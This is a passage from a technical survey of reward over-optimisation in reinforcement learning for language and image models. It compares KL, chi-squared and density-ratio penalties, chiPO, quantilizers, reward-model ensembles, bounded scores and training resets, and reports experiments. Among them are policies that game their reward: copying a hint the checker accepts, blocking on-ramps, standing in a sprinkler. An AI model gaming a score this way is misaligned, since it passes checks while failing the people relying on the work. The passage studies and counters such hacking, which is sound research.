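Exploits, meaning wrong answers that the checker accepts, can also displace nearly all other answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right final pair but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits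 and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

The optimum under a KL penalty would have kept exploits and correct answers about equally common, as they were in the mixture. To explain why training can depart from this, Moya and colleagues analysed training that follows the exact gradient in very small steps. Let q be the exploits' share of accepted answers, and let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log probabilities of the correct, exploiting and rejected groups. Then q grows whenever

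(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The term with q is never negative. It arises because exploits contribute to each update in proportion to how often the policy produces them. The other term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers. It can also be negative, which may stop the exploits from spreading.

All else equal, exploits that are common at the start are therefore more likely to spread than rare ones. In a simpler simulated task, accuracy rose throughout when exploits initially made up 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell from the start when they made up 50%.

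In the digit task, exploits came to dominate the outputs with very little movement away from the starting model. If that model reproduced its training mixture, raising exploits from 30% to 97.2% of outputs would take only about 1.05 nats of KL divergence. The policy's average density ratio, C, could be as low as 3.2, so a penalty that weighted rare outputs more heavily would have little effect.

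## Penalties that charge more for rare outputs

A KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio between the policy and the base model. A chi-squared penalty grows in proportion to the ratio itself, and a hard cap rules out any ratio above a chosen limit. Both hold rare exploits to a much smaller share of the policy's outputs than a KL penalty does, but they restrict good rare outputs just as strictly.

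### The cost of a density ratio

Suppose 1% of a policy's outputs are a million times more likely than under the base model. They add 0.14 nats to the KL divergence and about 10,000 to the chi-squared divergence. If they were a billion times more likely, they would add 0.21 nats and about 10 million, respectively.

The cheapest way to raise a set of outputs from a base probability of p to a share α has a chi-squared divergence of

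(α − p)² / (p(1 − p)).

Exploits with a base probability of one in a million can make up about 0.1% of outputs under a chi-squared budget of 1, compared with 9.5% under a KL budget of one nat.

A budget of 1 in one measure isn't equivalent to a budget of 1 in another, so a fairer comparison sets each budget just large enough to allow the same policy, one that draws only from the top-scoring 1% of the base model's outputs. The last two columns show the largest share of a policy's outputs that could be exploits under these budgets.

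| Limit on | Size of limit | Exploits with base probability of one in a million | One in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.99 | 99% | 99% |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 38% | 18% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 1% | 0.001% |
| Density ratio | 100 | 0.01% | 0.00000001% |

Total variation distance measures how much probability the policy has moved from some outputs to others. Moving 1% adds 0.01 to the distance, however rarely the base model produces the outputs that gain it. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a policy maximises its expected score under a limit on this distance, only the actions with the highest expected score gain probability. This holds even if the base model imitates the demonstrator perfectly. With a limit of 0.05, up to 5% of the policy's outputs could be an exploit that the base model would never produce. The limit caps the increase at five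 percentage points, which may be tolerable if the exploit is a clumsy sentence but not if it is a catastrophic action.

### A density ratio that is linear in the score

Write the chi-squared penalty as (β/2) χ²(π‖π0), which matches the halved definition that Huang, Block and colleagues use. Increasing the probability of an output y slightly changes the penalised objective at the rate

U(y) − β( π(y)/π0(y) − 1 ).

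At the optimum, this rate must be the same for every output that the policy still produces. Otherwise, moving probability from one output to another would improve the objective. Solving for the density ratio gives

π(y)/π0(y) = max( 0, (U(y) − λ)/β ),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy never produces outputs that score below λ, because the formula would otherwise give them negative probabilities.

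If no output scores below λ, then λ is the base model's average score minus β, and the density ratio is 1 + (U(y) − average)/β. An output that scores β above average becomes twice as likely as it was under the base model, and one that scores 2β above becomes three times as likely. Under a KL penalty, each additional β of score multiplies the density ratio by about 2.7.

At β = 0.1, exploits with a 2-point advantage are 21 times as likely under the chi-squared optimum as under the base model. If their base probability is one in a million, they make up 0.002% of outputs, compared with 99.8% under the KL optimum. But the same β doesn't make the two penalties equally strong, so we should also compare policies that do equally well on ordinary outputs.

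Suppose half of the ordinary outputs are good and score 1, the other half are poor and score 0, and the exploits score 3. For each row of the next table, we choose β separately for the two penalties so that both policies produce the same ratio of good to poor outputs.

| Good outputs per poor output | Exploits' share with KL penalty | Exploits' share with chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.015% | 0.0005% |
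| 99 | 1.9% | 0.0006% |
| 999 | 67% | 0.0006% |

The KL penalty removes nearly all the poor outputs only when β is small, but a small β also increases the effect of the exploits' 2-point lead over the good outputs. The chi-squared penalty removes the poor outputs completely at β = 0.5, where the exploits are only six times as likely as under the base model.

### Heavy tails with finite and infinite variance

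The policy's gain in average proxy score is the base model's average of the density ratio minus 1, multiplied by the score minus its average. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also gave the coverage bound, therefore limits the gain:

E_π[U] − E_π0[U] ≤ √( χ²(π‖π0) × Var_π0(U) ).

The chi-squared optimum reaches this limit exactly as long as no output scores below λ.

The Pareto distribution used earlier, with tail t^−3, has a variance of 0.75, so limiting the chi-squared divergence to 1 limits the gain to at most 0.87 points. The policy that gained 1,500 points with a KL divergence of 0.034 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about a trillion, so any reasonable limit would exclude it.

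The protection fails if the scores have infinite variance. For example, if the probability of a score above t falls as t^−1.5, the average score is finite but the variance is not. Moving 0.001% of the policy's outputs beyond a score of a million raises its average score by about 30 points, at a chi-squared divergence of 0.1. With a threshold of a trillion, a policy can make the same gain at a divergence of 0.0001. Catastrophic Goodhart is still possible under a chi-squared penalty, but it needs a heavier tail than under a KL penalty.

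### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues propose χPO, which changes one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO's implied score, β log(π/π0), χPO replaces the logarithm with

π/π0 + log(π/π0).

Suppose that β = 0.1 and the comparisons imply that one output should score 2 points above another whose probability has not changed. DPO fits this by making the better output 485 million times as likely as under the base model, while χPO makes it only about 18 times as likely.

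The density ratio on its own would correspond to a pure chi-squared penalty, whose optimum gives zero probability to every output below the cut-off. These outputs all have a density ratio of zero even though their scores differ, so their scores can't be recovered from the policy, as DPO's method requires. Adding a KL penalty keeps every probability positive, because the logarithm of the ratio goes to minus infinity as the ratio approaches zero. The KL penalty can have any positive weight without weakening the main guarantee.

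If scores differ by at most R points, the density ratio at the optimum is at most 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11, whereas a KL penalty alone allows a ratio of up to 22,000.

χPO also has the single-policy guarantee that the KL penalty lacks. To see why, let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on base samples. By the coverage bound, the policy's average error is at most about ε√C, where C is its average density ratio. The chi-squared penalty deducts about βC/2. However large C is,

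ε√C − βC/2 ≤ ε²/(2β).

The penalty offsets the error even when the base model covers the learned policy poorly. A KL penalty can't do this, because C can be arbitrarily large even when the KL divergence is only one nat.

Only the coverage of the benchmark policy, C°, remains. Up to constant factors, the learned policy's average true score falls short of the benchmark's by at most ε√C° + βC° + ε²/β. A large β makes the policy too cautious, and a small β lets it exploit the reward model's errors. The best β is about ε/√C°, but designers usually don't know ε or C°.

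The guarantee also has practical limits. Its error includes a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the scores, so a range of 5 points gives a factor of about 22,000. The guarantee also assumes that labellers' choices reflect a single underlying score. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that no method can offer a single-policy guarantee if labellers can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

In the earlier example with four outputs, the KL optimum at β = 0.05 produced the overrated rare output 96% of the time. With χPO's combined penalty and the same β, that falls to about 0.5%, and the average true score is 0.497, almost as high as the safe output's 0.5.

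Huang, Zhan and colleagues then compared χPO with DPO on summarising Reddit posts. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with three random seeds per setting, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
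| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference is well within the standard errors. χPO is much more robust to longer training and a poorly chosen β, though at β = 0.05 its win rate also fell by the fourth epoch.

χPO stayed closer to the base model in KL divergence at the same β. Some of its advantage could therefore come from using a stronger penalty, and the experiment did not include DPO runs with a β above 0.05. It shows that χPO is easier to tune, but not that its best policy is better than DPO's.

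### Proxies that correlate with the true score

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, justify a chi-squared penalty differently. They call a score a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true score over the situations the base policy encounters and the actions it takes in them. They define reward hacking as optimising a policy for the proxy and getting a lower true score than the base policy's. A policy whose true score has fallen from its peak but is still higher than the base policy's is over-optimised in the sense used here, but it isn't reward hacking by their definition.

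One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when everyone drives normally. But a policy trained to raise average speed blocks the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Their bound follows from splitting the proxy into two parts. Measure U and V in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. Then U = rV + √(1 − r²) W, where W has mean zero and variance one under the base policy and is uncorrelated with V. The average of W under the new policy is at most √χ², so

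gain in V ≥ (1/r) × [ gain in U − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ].

If r = 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, a proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees that the true score also rises. The largest possible proxy gain at that divergence is 1 standard deviation, which guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5.

For a single prompt, if β is large enough that no output is cut off, the linear formula for the optimum implies that the average true score changes by exactly Cov(U, V)/β, with the covariance taken under the base model. The average true score therefore rises whenever the proxy and the true score are positively correlated under the base model, even if the proxy badly misjudges particular rare outputs. This result no longer applies at smaller β, and as β approaches zero, the policy produces only the outputs with the highest proxy score, as it would under a KL penalty.

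In a task with many steps, an agent can't freely choose which situations it will face, and Laidlaw and colleagues caution that an improvement is difficult to guarantee in general. Their penalty is proportional to √χ², with a recommended coefficient that depends on r. Estimating r requires some measurements of the true score.

### Penalising situations as well as actions

Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that the penalty should compare the states the two policies visit, not only the actions they choose in each state. They use the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less.

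In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the proxy overweights the cost of insulin. A policy trained on it gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so its actions look similar, but over time the patient's glucose level moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the difference in states visited reflects this change much more than a penalty on the difference in actions.

The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply. They differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, because an early action can change every situation that follows.

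The researchers compared the penalties in five environments. The other simulated tasks were setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, where the proxy ignored some political costs, and watering tomatoes in a small grid, where standing in a sprinkler made every plant appear watered. The chatbot experiment used a large reward model for the true score and a smaller one for the proxy. The figures are median true scores over five random seeds, and higher is better.

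| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on states and actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
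| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Including states in the penalty made a large difference to glucose control, where penalties on actions alone gave no improvement over the base policy. Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence usually mattered less, except in the tomato task. For the chatbot, it added 0.13 points, less than the 0.27 standard deviation of the KL results across seeds. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on states alone did better than the corresponding chi-squared penalty, at −10.24 against −10.68.

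Each figure comes from the penalty coefficient that worked best for that method, and designers could not identify that coefficient without access to the true score. The chi-squared and occupancy penalties tended to work over a wider range of coefficients, which is probably the more useful result in practice.

The occupancy penalty is also harder to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and used its output to estimate the density ratio. Whether the base policy reaches a state once in a million steps or once in a billion, the discriminator's training data will probably contain no examples of it from the base policy, so the discriminator may underestimate the largest ratios, which affect chi-squared divergence most.

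### Capping the density ratio

A hard cap limits how many times more likely the policy can make any set of outputs than the base model does, whatever their scores. If the cap is 1/q, the policy with the highest proxy score draws at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the base model's outputs. Taylor studied these policies, called quantilizers, in 2016, and Cohen and colleagues describe the approach as closely related to KL regularisation.

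A quantilizer's guarantee covers any cost c(y) that is never negative:

E_π[c] ≤ (1/q) × E_π0[c].

This bound holds because the quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base model. Designers don't need to know what the cost is or how it relates to the score. If q is 1% and the base model makes a disastrous mistake once in a million attempts, the quantilizer makes it at most once in 10,000. The bound also holds for heavy-tailed costs with infinite variance, as long as the base model's average cost is finite.

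However, a quantilizer doesn't favour the best output over one that barely qualifies for the top fraction. With best-of-n, the density ratio rises gradually with an output's rank and approaches n only at the top. Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 1% both cap the density ratio at 100.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies two further variants. Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and selects one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(κU). At κ = 0 this is the same as sampling from the base model, and as κ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of outputs, equal to one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and keeps the highest-scoring output. Its density ratio is at most μ + 1.

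If base scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the exponentially tilted policy to reach the same average proxy score. A method with a capped ratio can therefore come very close to the KL optimum when no output scores far above the rest. The assumption of evenly spread scores rules out the exploits in the earlier examples, whose advantage was large compared with β.

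The paper presents reward hacking as inevitable for these methods, but its theorem shows only that the average true score has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. The score may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, there is only one peak to find.

Khalaf and colleagues find the peak in true score with the HedgeTune algorithm, which requires true scores for a sample of outputs. In soft best-of-n, the peak occurs where the true scores of the selected outputs have zero covariance with the ranks the proxy gives them. Beyond that point, favouring higher-ranked outputs more strongly lowers the average true score.

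They tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, with a proxy that matched the true score except among the top 5% of responses, where higher proxy scores meant lower true scores. From about 50 draws onwards, soft best-of-n with the best κ had an average true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. In a second test, small reward models trained on noisy labels served as proxies for a larger one. Where the true score would otherwise have declined, tuning the strength of selection again prevented it. Both tests show that it helps to know how strongly to select, but designers can find this out only if they can measure the true score on some outputs.

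### Sampling from the chi-squared optimum

In best-of-n, drawing more outputs improves the chance of finding a good one but also increases the largest density ratio. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the loss from reward-model errors grows roughly with ε√n. Even with the best choice of n, the shortfall from a well-covered benchmark can be of order ε^(2/3), while other methods can achieve order ε. If ε is 0.01, these shortfalls are 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

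An alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, draws from the chi-squared optimum without training. It first samples and scores outputs from the base model, then finds the value of λ for which the estimated density ratios average to one. Next it draws new outputs from the base model and accepts each with a probability proportional to its density ratio. It returns the first output it accepts, or, if it accepts none, one more sample from the base model.

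If scores range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the density ratio is at most 11, so the method needs about 11 draws on average to accept an output. Sampling from the KL optimum in the same way could take 22,000 draws.

In InferenceTimePessimism, β sets how far the policy can move, and the number of draws affects only how closely the samples match the intended policy. For a given β, more draws therefore can't push the method beyond its guarantee. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of draws grew, while InferenceTimePessimism improved without the later decline. Designers still have to choose β, and its best value depends on the reward model's error and the coverage of good answers.

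### What stricter penalties cost

The main objection to stricter penalties is that, like the KL penalty, they don't distinguish good rare outputs from bad ones. OpenAI's larger summariser had a KL divergence of 14 nats from its base model, which implies a chi-squared divergence of at least 1.2 million. A chi-squared limit of 99, as in the first table, would keep a policy within 4.6 nats of the base model and would have excluded this summariser.

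Weakening the penalty enough to allow the summariser would remove the protection. The summariser's KL penalty was 0.7 points, and for a chi-squared penalty to be no larger, β would have to be about 0.0000012 or less. At that value, exploits with a base probability of one in a million and a 2-point advantage would make up all of the optimal policy's outputs.

This problem gets worse as responses get longer. In the earlier 500-token example, where each token became 2.8% more likely, the density ratio of the whole response is about a million. A harmless shift in style can have the same chi-squared penalty as a single exploit with a base probability of one in a million. Estimates of the divergence also become unreliable, because a few samples with very large ratios can dominate the average.

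*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) criticises an earlier approach to best-of-n as too conservative in practice, because it rejects better responses that are only slightly unfamiliar. Its own method also uses pessimism, but its accuracy on GSM8K kept improving with more samples, while that of standard best-of-n rose and then fell. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that KL penalties could similarly limit how far an AI system exceeds human performance. The concern applies more strongly to penalties that grow faster as outputs become rarer.

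A strict penalty on rare outputs sacrifices little improvement if the base model already produces good answers fairly often, because the policy can favour those answers with modest density ratios. It sacrifices much more if the best answers are as rare as the exploits.

A stricter penalty also does little to prevent exploits that are already common, as in the digit task that Moya and colleagues studied. If exploits make up 30% of the base model's outputs and have the highest scores, a quantilizer with q as high as 30% could produce only exploits. Common exploits are easier to find, though, because a few dozen samples from the base model would probably include several. Designers could then correct the score.

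## Changing the score or the training instead

A stricter KL penalty discourages rare outputs whether they are good or bad. Other remedies are meant to make the score more reliable, or to keep the policy to outputs that are already scored accurately. Most have raised the true score in small experiments, some alongside a KL penalty and some in place of one. They tend to fail when several reward models share an error, or when an error extends smoothly over many outputs.

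### Bounding the score

Under exponential tilting, an extra point of proxy score multiplies an output's odds by the same factor however high the score already is. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, weaken this effect by training the policy on

σ(r − r_ref),

where r is the reward model's score for the policy's response, r_ref is its score for a base-model response to the same prompt, and σ is the function in the reward model's training loss. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is the predicted chance that a labeller would prefer the policy's response to the base model's. By default, the method averages this over ten base-model responses, though one works well too.

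Suppose that a typical base-model response scores 0, a good response scores 3 and an exploit scores 5. After the sigmoid transformation, the good response scores 0.953 and the exploit 0.993, so the exploit's lead shrinks from 2 points to 0.04. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the exploit relative to the good response by 1.5, compared with 485 million under the original scores.

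This works only if good responses already score near the top. If a good response scores 1 and an exploit scores 3, the exploit still scores 0.22 higher after the transformation. At β = 0.005, the value Fu and colleagues used, exploits that make up one in a million of the base model's outputs would make up nearly all of the optimal policy's.

Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and had another language model judge its responses against those of the model it started from. After one pass through the training prompts, the policy trained on raw scores won 0.1% of comparisons, adjusted for length, while the policy trained on the transformed score won 70.8%.

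Rescaling scores between their running minimum and maximum did almost as well, at 67.0%. Clipping them to within one standard deviation of their running average got 0.0%, probably because the clipping limits rise with the policy's scores. Rescaling also uses moving limits, but it makes each point of score count for less as the range widens.

The transformation did little to improve the best policy reached during training. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so exactly when training stops matters less. In these experiments, the transformed score also levelled off while the policy was still good, which gave the developers a signal to stop that the raw score does not provide.

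Some of the benefit probably comes from more stable training. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, which is hard when rewards are very large. With raw scores, the proxy score of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model eventually collapsed, which is a training failure rather than over-optimisation. The transformation helped less with GRPO, which has no critic.

Limiting the average proxy score is less effective. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* tested an earlier method, Constrained PPO, which keeps the average below a level where over-optimisation seems to begin. The proxy score stayed near the limit while the gold score kept changing, because policies with the same average proxy score can differ greatly in quality.

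A bound also distorts any goal in which rare, enormous outcomes matter. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain gain of 5 and a 1% chance of gaining 1,000. The gamble is worth 10 on average, but if the score is capped at 10, the gamble's average score is 0.1, while the certain gain still scores 5. The same problem affects losses. A response that scores 5 points below the base model's has a transformed value of 0.007, so even an infinitely worse response would lose only another 0.007. When the true score is heavy-tailed, bounding the proxy removes some errors but also the incentive to avoid disasters.

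### Taking a low estimate from several reward models

If several reward models disagree about an output, at least one of them must be wrong. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tested three ways of combining the scores U1 to U5:

- the average
- the lowest score
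- the average minus c times the variance of the five scores.

Suppose one of the five models overrates an exploit by 2 points and the other four score it correctly. The average then overrates it by 0.4 points, the variance rule overrates it by 0.08 points if c is 0.5, and the lowest score is correct. In the one-in-a-million example at β = 0.1, even a lead of 0.4 points would make exploits only 0.005% of outputs. But if all five models overrate the exploit by 2 points, the variance is zero and all three rules overrate it by 2 points. Exploits then make up 99.8% of outputs, as they would with one reward model.

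Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model to provide the true score and, in some experiments, deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation. With mislabelled data, the ensembles raised the final true score by about 75% compared with a single reward model, although the plain average still over-optimised.

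Under PPO, the cautious ensemble rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also took a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found a limit to this approach. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But in dialogue and summarisation, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 candidate outputs more than half the time.

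Reward models from the same pretraining run shared more errors than models from different runs. When outputs were selected using one model's scores, other models from its run also overrated them, while models from different runs scored them lower. Ensembles of separately pretrained models were therefore more robust than ensembles whose members differed only in later training. But pretraining several models is expensive, and Coste and colleagues had varied only the later training.

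Even the separately pretrained models shared some errors. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers. In one example, every reward model gave a positive score to a wordy reply that did not answer the question.

Combining scores also requires a common zero point. The usual loss doesn't set one, so each reward model's scores can be shifted by a different constant for each prompt. The lowest score might then come from the model with the lowest constant rather than the one that rates the response lowest relative to its own constant. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of each pair's scores, which keeps the scores centred near zero.

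Later work mostly confirms that ensembles help but do not solve the problem. Dai and colleagues found that PPO still over-optimised with an ensemble of four reward models, whether they used the lowest score or the variance rule. Fu and colleagues averaged the weights of five reward models into one, and the policy trained with it won 60.7% of comparisons, fewer than the policy trained with the bounded score. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) examines when averaging can help, given that some failures are common to every member.

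There are other ways to be pessimistic about the score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward model should predict a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. The distribution represents uncertainty directly, but it can still be narrow and centred on the wrong score when a response uses an unfamiliar exploit.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model against a policy. The policy samples several responses and selects those with high scores, while the reward model learns to give the selected responses low scores. The aim is to let developers optimise the score without a KL penalty. This search can expose exploits that a random test would miss, but because it starts from samples, it is likely to miss an exploit that the sampling policy produces only once in a million attempts.

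### Penalising text outside the reward model's data

Dai and colleagues propose penalising unsupported tokens, which are those given zero probability by their predictor of the reward model's training data. Reinforcement learning estimates the value of each token, which is the total reward expected after choosing it. For an unsupported token, the method replaces that estimate with the lowest possible value. It changes the estimates for other tokens only if those tokens lead to unsupported ones later.

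Once the policy uses only supported tokens, those tokens have the same values as in ordinary training. In theory, the method therefore finds the policy with the highest proxy score among those that use only supported tokens. This is an advantage over ensembles, which can lower the scores of familiar text too.

Dai and colleagues tested the method with proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. At all three sizes, the gold score kept rising with it, while most of the five comparison methods over-optimised. The number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low with this method, but rose sharply with the comparison methods as they over-optimised.

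The method doesn't penalise a response for being improbable overall. A 500-token response in which every token has a probability of 1% has a total probability of 10^−1,000, but could still contain no unsupported tokens. The policy can therefore produce good responses that a chi-squared penalty would exclude. The method also allows exploits made of ordinary tokens, such as a long, repetitive answer, if the reward model overrates them.

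The method can't correct mistakes that the reward model makes within its own data. Dai and colleagues also point out that the data may not support any good response to an unfamiliar prompt, and that human preferences are less consistent than the gold score.

### Penalising only suspicious images

Developers can also keep the KL penalty but apply it only where the score looks unreliable. GARDO, the method for image generators by He and colleagues, does this by comparing the proxy score with two other reward models. Let w be the share of the other images in a batch that an image outscores. The method calculates w separately for the proxy and for the two other models, and defines the image's uncertainty as

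w(proxy) − average of w(other models).

GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of each batch. If an image beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 10% and 20% on the two other scores, its uncertainty is 0.95 minus the average of 0.10 and 0.20, which is 0.80.

Suppose the selection were perfect, so that only exploits incurred the penalty. At the optimum, a small increase in the probability of an exploit must change the objective by as much as the same increase for the best unpenalised output. If exploits lead that output by Δ, this condition gives them a density ratio of

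exp(Δ/β − 1),

as long as they remain a small share of the total. With a lead of 2 points and β = 0.1, one-in-a-million exploits would still take over. At β = 0.4, they would make up only about 0.005% of outputs. The benefit is that designers can choose a large β for suspicious outputs without holding back the others.

In the following test, a text-reading program supplied the proxy score, and the policies trained for 600 steps. HPSv3 is a reward model trained on human preferences between images, and neither the proxy nor the uncertainty measure used it. Higher is better in every column.

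| Image model | Proxy score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| KL penalty on every image, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without its diversity bonus, β = 0.04 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| Full GARDO, β = 0.04 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

Full GARDO nearly matched the unpenalised model's proxy score and kept the base model's quality, but the selective penalty accounts for only part of this. GARDO also periodically replaces the base model with the current policy, and its diversity bonus raises the reward of good images that look unlike others for the same prompt. Without the bonus, the HPSv3 score remained below the base model's.

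In a second task, which tested whether images matched complex descriptions, full GARDO reached a proxy score of 0.95, compared with 0.81 when the KL penalty applied to every image. But its HPSv3 score was 9.27, lower than both the base model's 9.70 and the 10.17 reached with the penalty on every image, so some loss of quality remained.

The selective approach recovered good outputs that the base model rarely produces. After training with GARDO on prompts with one to nine objects, the model drew exactly ten objects in 38% of attempts. The base model did so in 1%, the model trained without a penalty in 28%, and the model trained with a uniform penalty at β = 0.04 in 9%.

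The method depends on the other reward models detecting the exploit. It also compares images only within a batch. If the policy puts the same flaw in every image, that flaw no longer changes their ranking, so the method might not detect the drop in quality. He et al. acknowledge the dependence on other reward models and leave open whether the method would require too many resources for video.

### Replacing the base model during training

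Replacing the base model with the current policy means that the KL penalty no longer measures the full distance from the original. Developers do this to allow continued improvement, but if every round of training reaches its optimum, it has the same effect as weakening the penalty. The first round gives π1 ∝ π0 exp(U/β), where ∝ means "proportional to". The second starts from π1 and multiplies by exp(U/β) again. After k rounds,

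πk ∝ π0 exp(kU/β) = π0 exp( U/(β/k) ).

The policy after k rounds is the optimum of a single round with penalty coefficient β/k. In the one-in-a-million example with a 2-point advantage and β = 0.5, the exploits' share of outputs would be 0.005% after one round, 0.3% after two, 14% after three, 90% after four and 99.8% after five. The penalty in each round applies only to that round's step, so several moderate steps can take the policy to an optimum that the original penalty would have prevented.

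Resets have sometimes worked much better than this predicts. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true score. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

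| Policy | Fixed base model, tuned β | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The researchers also tested whether a weaker penalty could explain the gain. According to the formula, five rounds at β = 0.3 should match one long run at β = 0.06. Both reached similar proxy scores, but the five rounds with resets gave a much higher gold score. Lowering β in steps, to β/i in round i, improved on a fixed β but did not match resets.

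The formula describes only the optimum, but a network's result also depends on the path training takes. Ackermann and colleagues found that within each round, the gradient of the average proxy score first grew and then shrank, with most of the shrinking after the score had stopped rising. As the gradient shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs. A reset may therefore keep the policy near outputs that the reward model scores more accurately, whereas a lower β still pulls the policy towards the original base model.

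The researchers put the KL penalty in the loss, which complicates the comparison. If they used k3, the usual estimator for GRPO, training would not aim for the exponentially tilted optimum, and k rounds would not be exactly equivalent to one round at β/k. The experiment shows that resets can improve the true score at a similar proxy score, but it doesn't isolate the reason.

Resets also take more training. Longer rounds generally worked better, but the researchers settled on 200 steps per round because longer ones needed too much compute. With direct preference optimisation, resets made little difference.

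### Steering training towards flat regions

If a smaller gradient goes with a more accurate score, training could reduce the gradient directly. Ackermann and colleagues drop the KL penalty and maximise

J − γ ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the policy's average proxy score, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's weights and γ sets the strength of the new penalty. A small gradient means that slight changes to the weights barely change the average score, so the policy is in a flat region.

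To apply this penalty, the training code computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it and computes it again using the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows which way to move the weights to make the gradient smaller. In the mathematics experiments, this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, still far less than the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

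The argument for flat regions assumes that similar responses deserve similar true scores. If the proxy gives two nearly equivalent responses very different scores, it must be wrong about at least one of them. Suppose that the true scores of similar responses differ by at most 0.1, but the proxy scores of some similar pairs differ by more than 2. If these pairs make up a share s of those that the policy produces, the reward model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

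2 (σ(2) − σ(0.1))² × s = 0.25s.

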